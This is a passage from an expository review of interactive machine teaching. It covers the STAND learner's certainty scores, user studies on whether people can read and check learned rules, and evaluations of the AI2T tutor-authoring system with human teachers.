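The third example removes the test for a right denominator of 5, so the certainty for 2/9 + 5/9 rises to 100%. For the multiplication problem, every route leads to a success. If the certainties for "right" and "wrong" had to add up to 100%, the program would therefore give a wrong action 100% certainty. STAND gives it a lower certainty because every success so far had a plus sign.

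The scores can also help choose the next problem. After two examples, 2/9 + 5/9 has a low score because it meets some of the surviving conditions but not others, so the teacher's answer would eliminate some of them.

### How well the score works

Weitekamp and colleagues tested STAND on artificial data in which many of the 400 features tended to occur together by coincidence. The correct condition had two alternatives, each with one or more tests. Near misses were common, so a program that found only part of an alternative would still do badly. Each of the 100 repetitions used 100 training examples, just 20 of them mistakes, and 2,000 test examples.

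The comparison included XGBoost, a popular method that trains a series of trees, each on the errors of the ones before it. The neural network had three hidden layers of 100 units. One version of STAND, called hierarchical shrinkage, adjusts its estimates for small groups towards those for the larger groups they came from, because a pattern in a handful of examples may be a coincidence. The last column shows how often corrected mistakes came back. Because this can happen, a decision tree has to be reread after each correction.

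| Method | Accuracy | Returning mistakes per refit |
|---|---|---|
| STAND with shrinkage | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| STAND without shrinkage | 90.0% | 2.6% |
| Decision tree | 88.6% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| Neural network | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| A version-space method that allows "or" | 55.5% | 0.04% |

Keeping the alternatives did little for accuracy by itself. Without shrinkage, STAND was only 1.4 points ahead of the decision tree, and each average had a standard error of 1.1 points. Keeping them improved stability more, with old mistakes returning about a third as often. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since the version-space method hardly ever repeated a mistake but was only slightly better than guessing.

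The gap was sometimes larger on real tasks. After 25 examples, STAND with shrinkage was 99.88% accurate on fractions and 99.43% on long addition, while the decision tree reached 98.8% and 95.4%. STAND got everything right in 35 of 40 runs on fractions and 16 of 40 on addition.

Weitekamp and colleagues also checked whether the certainty scores moved in the right direction during training. Ignoring changes of two percentage points or less, they counted how often a score for an unseen example moved towards the correct label. After about ten examples, STAND's scores did so 60–70% of the time, while the other methods' predictions were not much better than chance. Roughly a third of STAND's changes were still in the wrong direction, so a teacher can't conclude much from a rise in one score.

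Very high scores were more reliable. Actions that STAND with shrinkage rated 100% certain were correct 99.71% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many of the correct actions were rated 100% certain, so a program could achieve it while rating most of its actions lower.

Weitekamp and colleagues had found more mixed results with an earlier version in 2024. In long addition, the scores moved in the right direction less than half the time during the first 60 problems. They suggest that the program was still discovering new alternatives, so its collection of possible conditions was growing. XGBoost was also more accurate than STAND on predictions made with at least 90% confidence, at 98.35% versus 93.19% on addition and 99.39% versus 95.70% on fractions.

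The researchers defend STAND's lower figures by arguing that a score between 90% and 100% should leave some room for error. That is reasonable if the user treats the score as a probability, but someone looking for actions that need no further checking would have done better with XGBoost. An illustration of the AI2T interface shows two incorrect actions, each with a certainty of 97%. AI2T displays these scores to the people teaching it, but only half of the participants in one study noticed them.

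Unlike a classic version space, STAND can tolerate some incorrect labels. On six standard datasets, most of them noisy, it averaged 87.25% without shrinkage, compared with 85.84% for the decision tree and 88.57% for XGBoost. But with tens of thousands of very noisy examples, few branches led to the same group, and the program ran out of memory.

### Rules outside the learner's language

A certainty of 100% means that the conditions STAND has kept all give the same result for a case and that the case has all the expected features. This certainty can't account for conditions that the program can't express.

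If the designers of AddNum had forgotten to let it read the sign, it could still test whether the denominators are equal and whether the right-hand denominator is 5. After succeeding on 2/5 + 1/5, failing on 2/5 + 1/3 and succeeding on 1/7 + 3/7, it would keep only the test for equal denominators. Given 2/5 × 1/5, it would then add the numerators with 100% certainty. When the sign was among its features, its certainty for the same wrong action was 50%.

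The artificial data couldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers built every correct condition from the 400 features available to the program. The precision of 99.71% therefore applies to a program that already has the features it needs. For a new task, perhaps nobody knows in advance whether the program has them.

STAND can also miss conditions that its language can express. It builds each condition one test at a time and keeps a test only if it is nearly the best at that point. Suppose a skill should act when two boxes are both full or both empty. Checking one box alone may not help, so STAND could discard both tests before combining them.

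The score also doesn't measure whether the skill's calculation is correct. A skill that learned from 2x + 2x to multiply coefficients might get a high score for 2y + 2y, where its answer is correct, and a low one for 3x + 3x. The low score would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the skill should have added the coefficients.

Examples can eventually reveal that a skill is missing a test. Once the teacher rejects the sum for 2/5 × 1/5, the version of AddNum with no feature for the sign has two examples, 2/5 + 1/5 and 2/5 × 1/5, with identical features but opposite labels, so no condition built from those features can separate them. Someone who finds such a pair can look at the two problems to tell whether the teacher made a mistake or the program needs another feature.

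## Whether people can read the learned skills

To spot a missing feature or a stored constant, a person has to read the rule correctly. Researchers often assume that people can. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that called a type of formal logic interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

A researcher could test someone who has just read AddNum by asking what the program will write for 1/7 + 3/7, which measures Lipton's simulatability. The researcher could also ask the person to solve new problems with the rule, to say whether a version that doesn't check the sign will ever fail, or to repair that version.

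A person may pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone can follow the faulty version perfectly on 1/7 + 3/7 without noticing the mistake, because it appears only in multiplication problems and they would have to think of one to find it. Most experiments have tested whether people can follow or use a rule. Fewer have tested whether people can find a mistake, and none of the main experiments asked participants to repair a rule.

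### Predicting the output

Paleja and colleagues had 20 university students work out by hand which task a scheduling model would choose. Each student used an ordinary neural network and a decision tree converted from a Personalized Neural Tree. With the tree, the students got more answers right (p < 0.01) and took less time (p < 0.01), and they rated it more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.05). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally easy to use, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

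The models were much smaller than the ones in the main scheduling experiment. They chose among only three tasks, and the researchers rounded the weights to the nearest 0.25 so that people could finish in a reasonable time. People were not significantly faster with the tree than with another kind of network, which scored each task separately (p = 0.37), although they were still more accurate with the tree. Even a small network takes a lot of arithmetic to work through, so it is a weak baseline. The study shows that people follow a small tree better than a small network, but not how well they would follow a tree of realistic size.

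Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared models that people usually consider readable. Their 1,000 participants calculated a model's output for a given input and answered questions about how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Participants were less accurate at both tasks when the number of operations was higher.

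Showing people more of a model can even make them worse at predicting its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used two linear models of apartment prices in New York. One had two features and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other had eight features. The two models predicted the same price for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions.

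In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Everyone had first seen ten apartments with the model's predictions, so people without the weights could still base their guesses on those examples. A second experiment gave the same result.

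### Using a rule to solve new problems

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for learning systems, which a system meets if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the training examples. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) turned this standard into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

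They tested Metagol, which learns logic programs. These consist of rules such as

`p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).`

The rule means that X has relation p to Y if X has relation p1 to some Z and Z has relation p1 to Y. If p1 means "parent", then p means "grandparent". Muggleton and colleagues disguised this relation as a made-up chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog, the programming language in which Metagol writes its rules.

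Half of the students (22) first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions about new cases. After they read Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24. Their earlier practice on a similar test explains at most a small part of the improvement, because the students who saw the rules without attempting the problem first averaged 4.33.

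The learned rules therefore helped people do something they could hardly do from examples alone. But the rules were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the students would have noticed a wrong one.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that even correct rules can make people worse at a task. They measured the effect of an explanation as

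E = C_ex − C,

where C_ex is the accuracy of people who study examples along with an explanation based on the learned rules, and C is the accuracy of people who study only the examples. If E is negative, the explanation is harmful.

Participants played the Island Game, a disguised form of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and win by holding all three on an island or three with the same resource. A player has a "pair" when they hold two of the three territories they need and the third is free. The main comparison included 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low.

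| Moves needed to win | Learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make the move that wins. | No significant effect |
| Two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. | Helpful (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make a move that gives you one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two. | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window. A rule has to be small enough to learn, and using it has to take less effort than solving the problem without it.

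They measure the first condition by the number of programs a learner might have to consider. For a program with n rules, this is

mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of templates for rules, p is the number of relations available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven.

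The measure for the second condition is the number of symbols a person would have to keep track of while applying the rule. Making a single move on a board with nine squares comes to 34 units, mainly because the person has to remember the board before and after the move. The rule for winning in one move doesn't reduce the total, since the player still has to look for the winning move. The rule for winning in two moves does reduce it, because it replaces some looking ahead with counting pairs.

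The theory fits the results, but the experiment wasn't an independent test of it, because Ai and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could handle. They estimated two for the online participants and four for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy each group could describe. The student group had only nine usable participants and showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either, perhaps because many people already knew how to play. The evidence that a correct rule can do harm is therefore quite weak.

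People may be able to learn a long strategy in smaller pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a later trial, using an efficient sorting method, in which people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones.

### Finding a mistake

People seem to have much more trouble checking a rule than following it. Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring back a flag while avoiding stationary red players. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which can express that something must be true at some point or throughout a period. For example, G[0,10](x > 2) means that x stays above 2 from time 0 to time 10.

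Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned towards judging specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found a winning plan. A specification is unsafe if it allows even one losing plan, so finding a winning plan doesn't show that it is valid.

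Neither translating the formulas into English nor presenting them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar symbols are the main obstacle. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify and check systems, were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method, but their subtitle describes the logic as still tricky "even when showing your work".

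Checking AddNum should be easier, because it has only two conditions and acts on one screen at a time. But a person approving a skill for a tutoring system faces the same kind of question as Siu and colleagues' participants, because the skill has to act correctly on every problem it might be used on.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's weights would help people correct its mistakes. One test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants saw the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

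| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Prices were typical of New York. | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high. | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model. | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. | Yes without the warning, but no significant difference with it |

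The researchers think the weights distracted people from the strange apartment. This fits the last two experiments, in which people either thought about the apartment before seeing the model or were warned to look at the apartment more closely.

The experiments used a price formula, and participants estimated prices rather than inspecting the model, so the results may not carry over to someone who checks a skill for faults. The researchers designed the unusual apartments after reading the weights and noticing that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly, so the weights did help experts who were looking for a weakness, even though they hindered participants who were estimating prices.

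### What makes a rule hard to read

A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed 78 students programs that defined four family relations. All the students had taken a Prolog course. The researchers called each relation p, asked the students seven questions about it, and had them suggest a descriptive name. The table gives the number of rules in the basic version of each program.

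| Relation | Rules | Students who named it correctly | Average score with a correct name | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The longest program was among the easiest, though practice may partly explain this, since everyone saw the programs in the same order. "Ancestor" came last and was still the hardest. It is recursive, meaning it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. The definition is short, but the reader has to apply it several times to identify a distant ancestor.

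Adding a helper relation for "parent" cuts the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but this made at most a small difference. The difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.09) only when the other relations also had meaningless names and the students hadn't yet tried to name the program.

The eight rules for "great-grandparent" cover different combinations of mothers and fathers and all lead to the same conclusion, so they can't conflict. Skills can conflict, because they lead to actions. Consider two skills that a fraction learner might have:

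- **CopyDen:** If the denominators are equal, write the left denominator in the denominator of the answer.
- **MultiplyDen:** If the sign is a multiplication sign, multiply the denominators and write the result in the denominator of the answer.

CopyDen and MultiplyDen are both easy to understand. For 2/5 + 1/5, only CopyDen applies, and it writes the correct denominator, 5. For 2/3 × 1/5, only MultiplyDen applies, and it correctly writes 15. Both apply to 2/5 × 1/5, where CopyDen would write 5 and MultiplyDen would write the correct denominator, 25.

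To predict the answer, the reader has to know how the program chooses between the two skills. Suppose CopyDen has been right 18 times out of 20 and MultiplyDen five times out of five. The program will write 5 if it picks the skill with more successes, but 25 if it picks the one with the higher success rate. The reader can't tell from the rules which method the program uses. The reader also has to notice that both skills can apply to the same problem, and with ten skills there are 45 pairs to check.

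Designers could avoid the conflict by putting the rules in a fixed order, but then each rule depends on the ones before it. Muggleton and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared such ordered lists with sets of separate rules. With separate rules, people were three times as accurate at describing what the model put in each category, and needed less time and fewer words. The hierarchical task network in AI2T could also avoid the conflict by keeping CopyDen and MultiplyDen in different methods, but the reader would then have to know the network as well as the rules.

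The reader's background matters too. Before their experiment with the family relations, Muggleton and colleagues tried the questions on 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic and programming, and 13 of them answered each question correctly. Siu and colleagues also found that people more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

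People who know a formal notation can still misinterpret specifications written in it. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students in a course on formal specifications, who recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. They also cite Vinter, who found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did.

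Muggleton and colleagues found that programs were easier to understand when they used names such as "mother" and "father" instead of meaningless ones. But a reader who recognises the words may rely on what they know about families or fractions instead of working through the rule, and so could miss a mistake in it.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two measurements that a computer can make, the time a policy takes to choose an action and the policy's size in bytes. They are based on Lipton's distinction between following one decision and reading a whole model.

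Every policy is rewritten as a plain sequence of arithmetic and comparisons before it is measured. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when their numbers of parameters were very different, because a short command can stand for a lot of calculation.

Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. No single type of policy best balanced performance and readability on every task. They also report that their measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that larger trees are harder to read.

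But the measurements cover only the amount of text and calculation. Renaming `Equals` to G0034 would hardly change either amount, although Muggleton and colleagues' results suggest that a reader would notice the difference. The measurements also wouldn't show that CopyDen and MultiplyDen can conflict.

*DiPRL* (2026) and *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) both present methods for learning policies as programs that are meant to be readable, but both leave studies with people to future work. It is still unclear whether people would have the same problems with these programs that they had with logic puzzles and price formulas.

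One rule in *Scheduling That Speaks* gives some reason to expect that they do:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, then MWR.

MWR means giving priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO is high when many operations are available, and ST is high when their durations vary a lot. According to the paper, the rule tends to avoid MWR when ST is high. That is correct, but the rule can still choose MWR in such cases. For example, if ST is 1, AO is 0.8 and the other features are 0, the total is 1.00 + 0.96 − 1.84 = 0.12, so the program chooses MWR. A reader has to calculate the total to predict this choice, because the explanation alone suggests the opposite.

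## Deciding when the learner has learned the task

People can follow a rule correctly and still miss what is wrong with it, so someone training a program may prefer to judge it by what it does. For example, a teacher who has taught a learner to work with fractions might see it solve three problems in a row without a mistake. She then has to decide whether to give it to her students or set it a fourth problem.

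Programming a tutor by hand usually takes 200 to 300 hours for each hour of instruction, according to *An Interaction Design for Machine Teaching to Develop AI Tutors* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2020). Training a program instead saves time, but the saving is worth little if the teacher stops before the program has learned the task.

### Why one correct solution isn't enough

A tutoring system has to judge whatever a student does next. In the fraction tutor, students may fill in the four conversion boxes in any of 24 orders. A learner that always fills them in from left to right would solve every problem, but a tutor built from it would reject a student who started with the box on the right.

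Researchers therefore use a stricter measure, called model-tracing completeness. If A(s) is the set of all correct next actions in state s, and P(s) is the set of actions that the learner permits there, then

completeness = (number of states where P(s) = A(s)) / (number of reachable states).

A state counts as a failure if even one action is missing or wrong. In the addition tutor that Weitekamp and colleagues used in 2020, a learner trained on a single route through each problem could have scored at most 55%, because the other 45% of the states lie on alternative routes.

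The teacher may get no sign that the learner has learned only part of a task. MacLellan, Harpstead and colleagues (2015), in *Authoring Tutors with Complex Solutions*, taught SimStudent to design simple experiments, such as testing how a burner's heat affects how fast ice melts. A correct design changes the heat between two trials and keeps two other variables constant. There are eight such designs, because the heat can change in two ways and each of the other variables can stay at either of two values. SimStudent learned to keep the other variables at the first value on the list, which covers at most two of the eight. It asks for a demonstration only when it has no correct step to suggest, and in this task it always had a correct step.

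The researchers found the gap by reading the rules, which were simple enough to check directly. They then demonstrated some of the missing designs, and SimStudent had a complete set of rules after seven demonstrations and 23 yes-or-no answers. MacLellan and colleagues estimated that an expert who made no errors could do this in 2.12 minutes, compared with about 27 minutes using example tracing, a common method in which the author demonstrates every solution and the software records them.

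It is less clear how much freedom students need. MacLellan and colleagues cite an experiment with three versions of an algebra tutor, in which students who could choose among more routes to the answer learned no more than the others. Still, a tutor that rejects a correct step misinforms the student. Weitekamp and colleagues also see a use for completeness outside teaching. A program that has learned one good course of cancer treatment may recommend a dangerous, unchecked alternative when the hospital runs out of the first drug.

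### Teachers who stopped too early

In the 2020 study, ten graduate students of educational technology taught an Apprentice Learner to add three-digit numbers. At each step, the program listed all the actions it classified as correct, and the participants could mark each one right or wrong. The researchers gave them 11 problems that covered all eight patterns of carrying and included columns that reach ten only because of the carry from the previous column. About 9% of random three-digit problems contain such a column, so a teacher who picked 11 problems at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none.

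None of the ten participants reached 100%. The median was 92% after 41 minutes, and most of them believed they had finished. The learner was capable of more, since the researchers could train it to 100% themselves in about 20 minutes.

Some participants judged only the first action on the list, and others moved on without demonstrating the correct actions that were missing. The researchers often had to remind participants of the goal, so they might have done worse without the reminders. Participants were usually unaware of their teaching mistakes, which were hard to undo because the program gave a wrong label as much weight as a later correction. A single wrong demonstration could broaden a where-pattern so much that the program proposed a very large number of actions, most of them wrong.

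The list showed a formula for each skill, such as `(E0 + E1 + E2) % 10`, which gives the ones digit of a sum. It also named the boxes the skill would use, but some had arbitrary names such as "div64". Participants didn't find these descriptions very helpful, and often clicked through the list to see each action on the screen instead.

Participants also tried example tracing. They completed an average of 20% of the work with it, compared with 85% with the Apprentice Learner in about the same time. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is large. Even so, participants felt more confident that the parts they had finished with example tracing were complete.

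In *Domain General Tutor Authoring with Apprentice Learner Models*, MacLellan and Koedinger (2020) used the Apprentice Learner to build tutors in eight subjects, so the range of subjects it could handle was not the main obstacle. But when Weitekamp and colleagues introduced AI2T in November 2024, they wrote that untrained users of SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner had failed to produce fully complete tutors, and that the systems' developers had also failed in some studies.

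### AI2T with a perfect teacher

Weitekamp and colleagues first tested AI2T with a program as the teacher. The program graded every proposed action correctly, demonstrated every missing one, and always gave the right formula and boxes. Each version of the learner practised on 100 problems and was then tested on 100 new ones, and the researchers repeated this 40 times.

The table shows average completeness at the end of training and the number of runs that reached 100%. A random forest combines many decision trees, here 100, each trained on a different sample of the examples.

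| Learner | Addition, average | Addition, complete runs | Fractions, average | Fractions, complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAND with the task hierarchy | 100.0% | 40 of 40 | 99.99% | 38 of 40 |
| STAND alone | 98.62% | 19 of 40 | 99.99% | 38 of 40 |
| Decision tree | 96.97% | 10 of 40 | 99.88% | 38 of 40 |
| XGBoost | 98.01% | 3 of 40 | 97.34% | 27 of 40 |
| Random forest | 95.53% | 0 of 40 | 98.97% | 11 of 40 |

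Adding the task hierarchy, which stores the order of the steps separately from the skills, raised the number of complete runs on addition problems from 19 to 40. It did not change the number on fractions problems, where simpler preconditions are usually enough. STAND learned fractions faster than a decision tree did. After 20 problems, STAND averaged 98.72% without the hierarchy, while the tree averaged 88.15%. Speed matters because few people will work through 100 problems.

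A high average doesn't guarantee a finished tutor. In fractions, the random forest had a better average than XGBoost but fewer than half as many complete runs, presumably because its errors were smaller and more widespread. Even with an average of 99%, a student working through an eight-step fraction problem would meet an error about 8% of the time if errors fell independently across states.

### AI2T with human teachers

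In the first user study, ten graduate students taught the early version of AI2T, which had no task hierarchy. They began with the easier form of addition, in which every carry box is filled in, and only three reached 100%. Eight went on to fractions, where only two reached 100%. The interface drew every order of the steps as a separate path, and most participants graded all the paths, although they probably didn't need to.

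For the second study, the researchers added the hierarchy and displayed steps as a single group when they could be done in any order. A new window took the teacher through each proposed action, then prompted her to demonstrate any that were missing. The ten new participants were nine graduate students and one professional who builds educational software. Six said they had little programming experience.

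Each participant taught AI2T the normal form of addition and then fractions, and stopped when they believed AI2T would handle any new problem correctly. The researchers answered questions and pointed out when someone was teaching the wrong procedure, but refused to advise on when to stop. They then tested what it had learned on 100 new problems.

Eight of the ten people reached 100% on addition, and five did on fractions. The median training time was 22 minutes for each task. For addition, everyone started with the same seven problems, while for fractions they had to choose all the problems themselves.

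| Participant | Addition | Fractions | Fraction problems taught | Used the certainty scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 20 | No |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 18 | Yes |
| 3 | 100% | 96.31% | 16 | No |
| 4 | 100% | 88.52% | 13 | Yes |
| 5 | 90.96% | 40.18% | 9 | No |
| 6 | 100% | 98.87% | 10 | No |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 14 | Yes |
| 8 | 89.16% | 38.73% | 14 | No |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 18 | Yes |
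| 10 | 100% | 100% | 21 | No |

Participants 5 and 8 made teaching mistakes that they never tracked down and fixed. According to Weitekamp and colleagues, one of the more damaging mistakes is teaching a wrong skill, either by demonstrating the wrong value or by accepting the wrong formula for a correct value. More practice might not have helped the two participants, since both believed the program had learned the task.

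Participants 3, 4 and 6 probably stopped too soon in fractions, since the researchers found no uncorrected mistakes in their screen recordings. Participants could not have relied on a set number of problems, because 14 were enough for participant 7 and 16 were too few for participant 3. What the problems have in common probably matters as much as how many there are.

The results are encouraging, but ten people are too few to estimate success rates precisely. If we treat them as a random sample of possible users, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97% for addition and from 19% to 81% for fractions. The participants also differed from the people who might use such a tool most. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) describes the lack of trials with teachers as a gap in research on interactive authoring tools, and AI2T's two studies didn't fill it.

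The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions of AI2T, and several things changed at once, so the studies can't show which change helped. The simulations suggest that the hierarchy caused much of the improvement on addition problems. The hierarchy made little difference in the fractions simulations, so the better interface is a more likely explanation there, though the difference between two out of eight and five out of ten could easily be chance.

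### What the participants judged

The participants never saw the task hierarchy that AI2T had learned. They checked its formulas for their demonstrations, marked its proposed actions right or wrong, and could see a certainty score beside each action. The interface also drew a graph of the possible solutions to the current problem, which showed what the program would do on that problem but not its rules. AI2T's success therefore shows that people without much programming experience can train explicit skills, but it gives little evidence about whether they can read those skills.

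Five participants noticed the certainty scores, and four of them considered the scores when deciding whether to stop. They took a low score as a sign that AI2T needed more practice on similar problems, and one said they would have stopped earlier without the scores. Three of these four reached 100% in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. If the scores made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Participants who noticed the scores may also have been more careful. Weitekamp and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment to test whether the scores help.

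The scores don't show whether the program has missed a correct action, and a larger experiment wouldn't change that. STAND computes them by comparing the conditions that still fit the examples, and it scores only the actions that the program proposes. In the simulations, actions with a score of 100% were correct 99.81% of the time in addition and every time in fractions. But if AI2T had learned only two of the eight designs for the ice experiment, it could have shown 100% beside both, because the six missing designs would have had no scores.

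A teacher also can't assume that the learner will still solve earlier problems correctly. When Weitekamp and colleagues tested STAND, they found that corrected mistakes sometimes return. The teacher may have no reason to go back to the old problems.

### How much testing can show

A teacher could ignore the scores and simply test the program. Suppose it fails on a share p of all problems. The probability that it passes n random problems without a failure is

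(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 100, this probability falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. A program that passes all 100 random problems could therefore still fail on up to about 3% of problems, at 95% confidence. This applies to every score of 100% in the table above. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the program would have to pass about 3,000 problems without a failure. The calculation also assumes that students will get the same kind of problems as those in the test, and that the teacher hasn't used the test problems to correct the program.

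In three-digit addition, we can test the learner on every problem instead of a sample. There are 900 three-digit numbers, which make 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs. With about ten states per problem, a full test would involve around eight million checks. If each took a thousandth of a second, a computer would finish in a little over two hours.

This kind of test works equally well for a neural network, because it measures only behaviour. If a network and a set of rules both passed, the rules would deserve no more trust than the network on those 810,000 problems.

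The computer needs a list of every correct action in every state. Weitekamp and colleagues had a finished tutor that could supply this information, but a teacher who had one wouldn't need to train another. A teacher without one could compare all 810,000 of the program's final answers with a calculator's. This would reveal wrong sums, but not whether the program would reject a student who wrote the carry first.

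### What reading the skills adds

Fractions can have numerators and denominators of any size, so nobody can run every problem. Someone who can read the conditions may be able to divide the problems into a few cases instead. Suppose the learner has three methods with these conditions:

- **Add:** the denominators are equal.
- **Convert, then add:** the sign is a plus and the denominators are unequal.
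- **Multiply:** the sign is a multiplication sign.

The conditions depend only on the sign and on whether the denominators are equal, so there are four cases.

| Sign | Denominators | Methods that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | Equal | Add |
| Plus | Unequal | Convert, then add |
| Multiplication | Equal | Add and Multiply |
| Multiplication | Unequal | Multiply |

In the third row, the learner would wrongly allow a student to add when the task is to multiply. A random test could miss this fault. If half the problems are multiplications and the denominators are random whole numbers from 2 to 50, only about 1% of problems fall into this case, and a test of 100 problems would include none of them about 36% of the time.

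The table also shows that the Add method is the faulty part. It needs another condition, "the sign is a plus". With that condition, exactly one method applies in each row, whatever numbers the fractions contain. We can't make the same argument about the neural network in the earlier experiments, because nobody can see from its weights that its choice depends on only two facts out of 2,000 inputs.

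The argument covers only the choice of method. It assumes that `Equals` correctly compares the denominators and that each method correctly carries out its steps. A few ordinary tests are a better way to check whether the program writes "6.0" where the tutor expects "6".

Participants in the AI2T studies couldn't make this kind of repair. To remove a bad skill, they had to delete every example that supported it, one by one. Weitekamp and colleagues propose letting teachers delete or edit a whole skill, and they expect bad skills to be relatively easy to find. Wrong labels are harder to find. They suggest that STAND might flag them, since a mislabelled example may end up in a separate group, but they haven't tested this. It is also unclear whether teachers could find a faulty condition by themselves, since people did poorly at checking specifications, and with SimStudent it was researchers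 who read the rules and noticed the missing designs.

A repair also shortens the next test for someone who can read the conditions. Adding "the sign is a plus" can't make the Add method act in any new cases, so the reader only has to check that it still works for additions with equal denominators and that Multiply now handles the third row alone. After retraining a neural network to fix the same fault, the teacher would have to test all four cases again, because the new weights could have changed its behaviour in any of them.

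## Using the learner as a model of how people learn

A program that runs a tutoring system should get every step right, but one that models students should make the mistakes students make, about as often as they do, and stop making them after the same lessons. Readable rules are useful here because a researcher can work out what each part of a rule predicts about students. But people may learn the same procedure in a different way than the program does, and a researcher can't tell whether they do by reading the rule.

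Many older models of human problem solving began with rules that researchers wrote by hand. MacLellan pointed out in 2016 that such models usually explain how practice improves a procedure people already know, but not how they first learned it. A simulated learner builds its rules from lessons, so researchers can compare its learning with a student's from start to finish.

In 2021, Weitekamp and colleagues proposed six requirements for a model of human learning. It should perform as well or as badly as people do, improve at the same rate, use similar materials, learn from the same kinds of instruction, make a similar variety of errors, and use the same general learning methods. Researchers can see from classroom records how students perform and what mistakes they make, but they have to infer the students' learning methods.

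### Final performance and learning curves

Final performance is the easiest part of human learning for a model to match. After enough practice, a student, a rule learner and a neural network all give 3/5 as the answer to 1/5 + 2/5, but a pocket calculator gives the same answer without learning.

A learning curve is more informative because it shows how often learners make an error on a skill at their first chance to use it, their second, and so on. According to Weitekamp and colleagues, people master a simple skill after roughly 5 to 20 examples and practice problems. The rule learner in the 2025 experiment learned about that fast, while the neural networks were hundreds of times slower.

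To draw such a curve, researchers have to know which steps use the same skill. Experts usually draw up the list of skills, but Li, Matsuda and colleagues (2011), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery*, got one from SimStudent. They taught it with 40 algebra problems, then labelled each step in real students' work with the SimStudent rule that applied to it. To compare this list with the experts', they used a standard statistical model:

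log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖTₖ)

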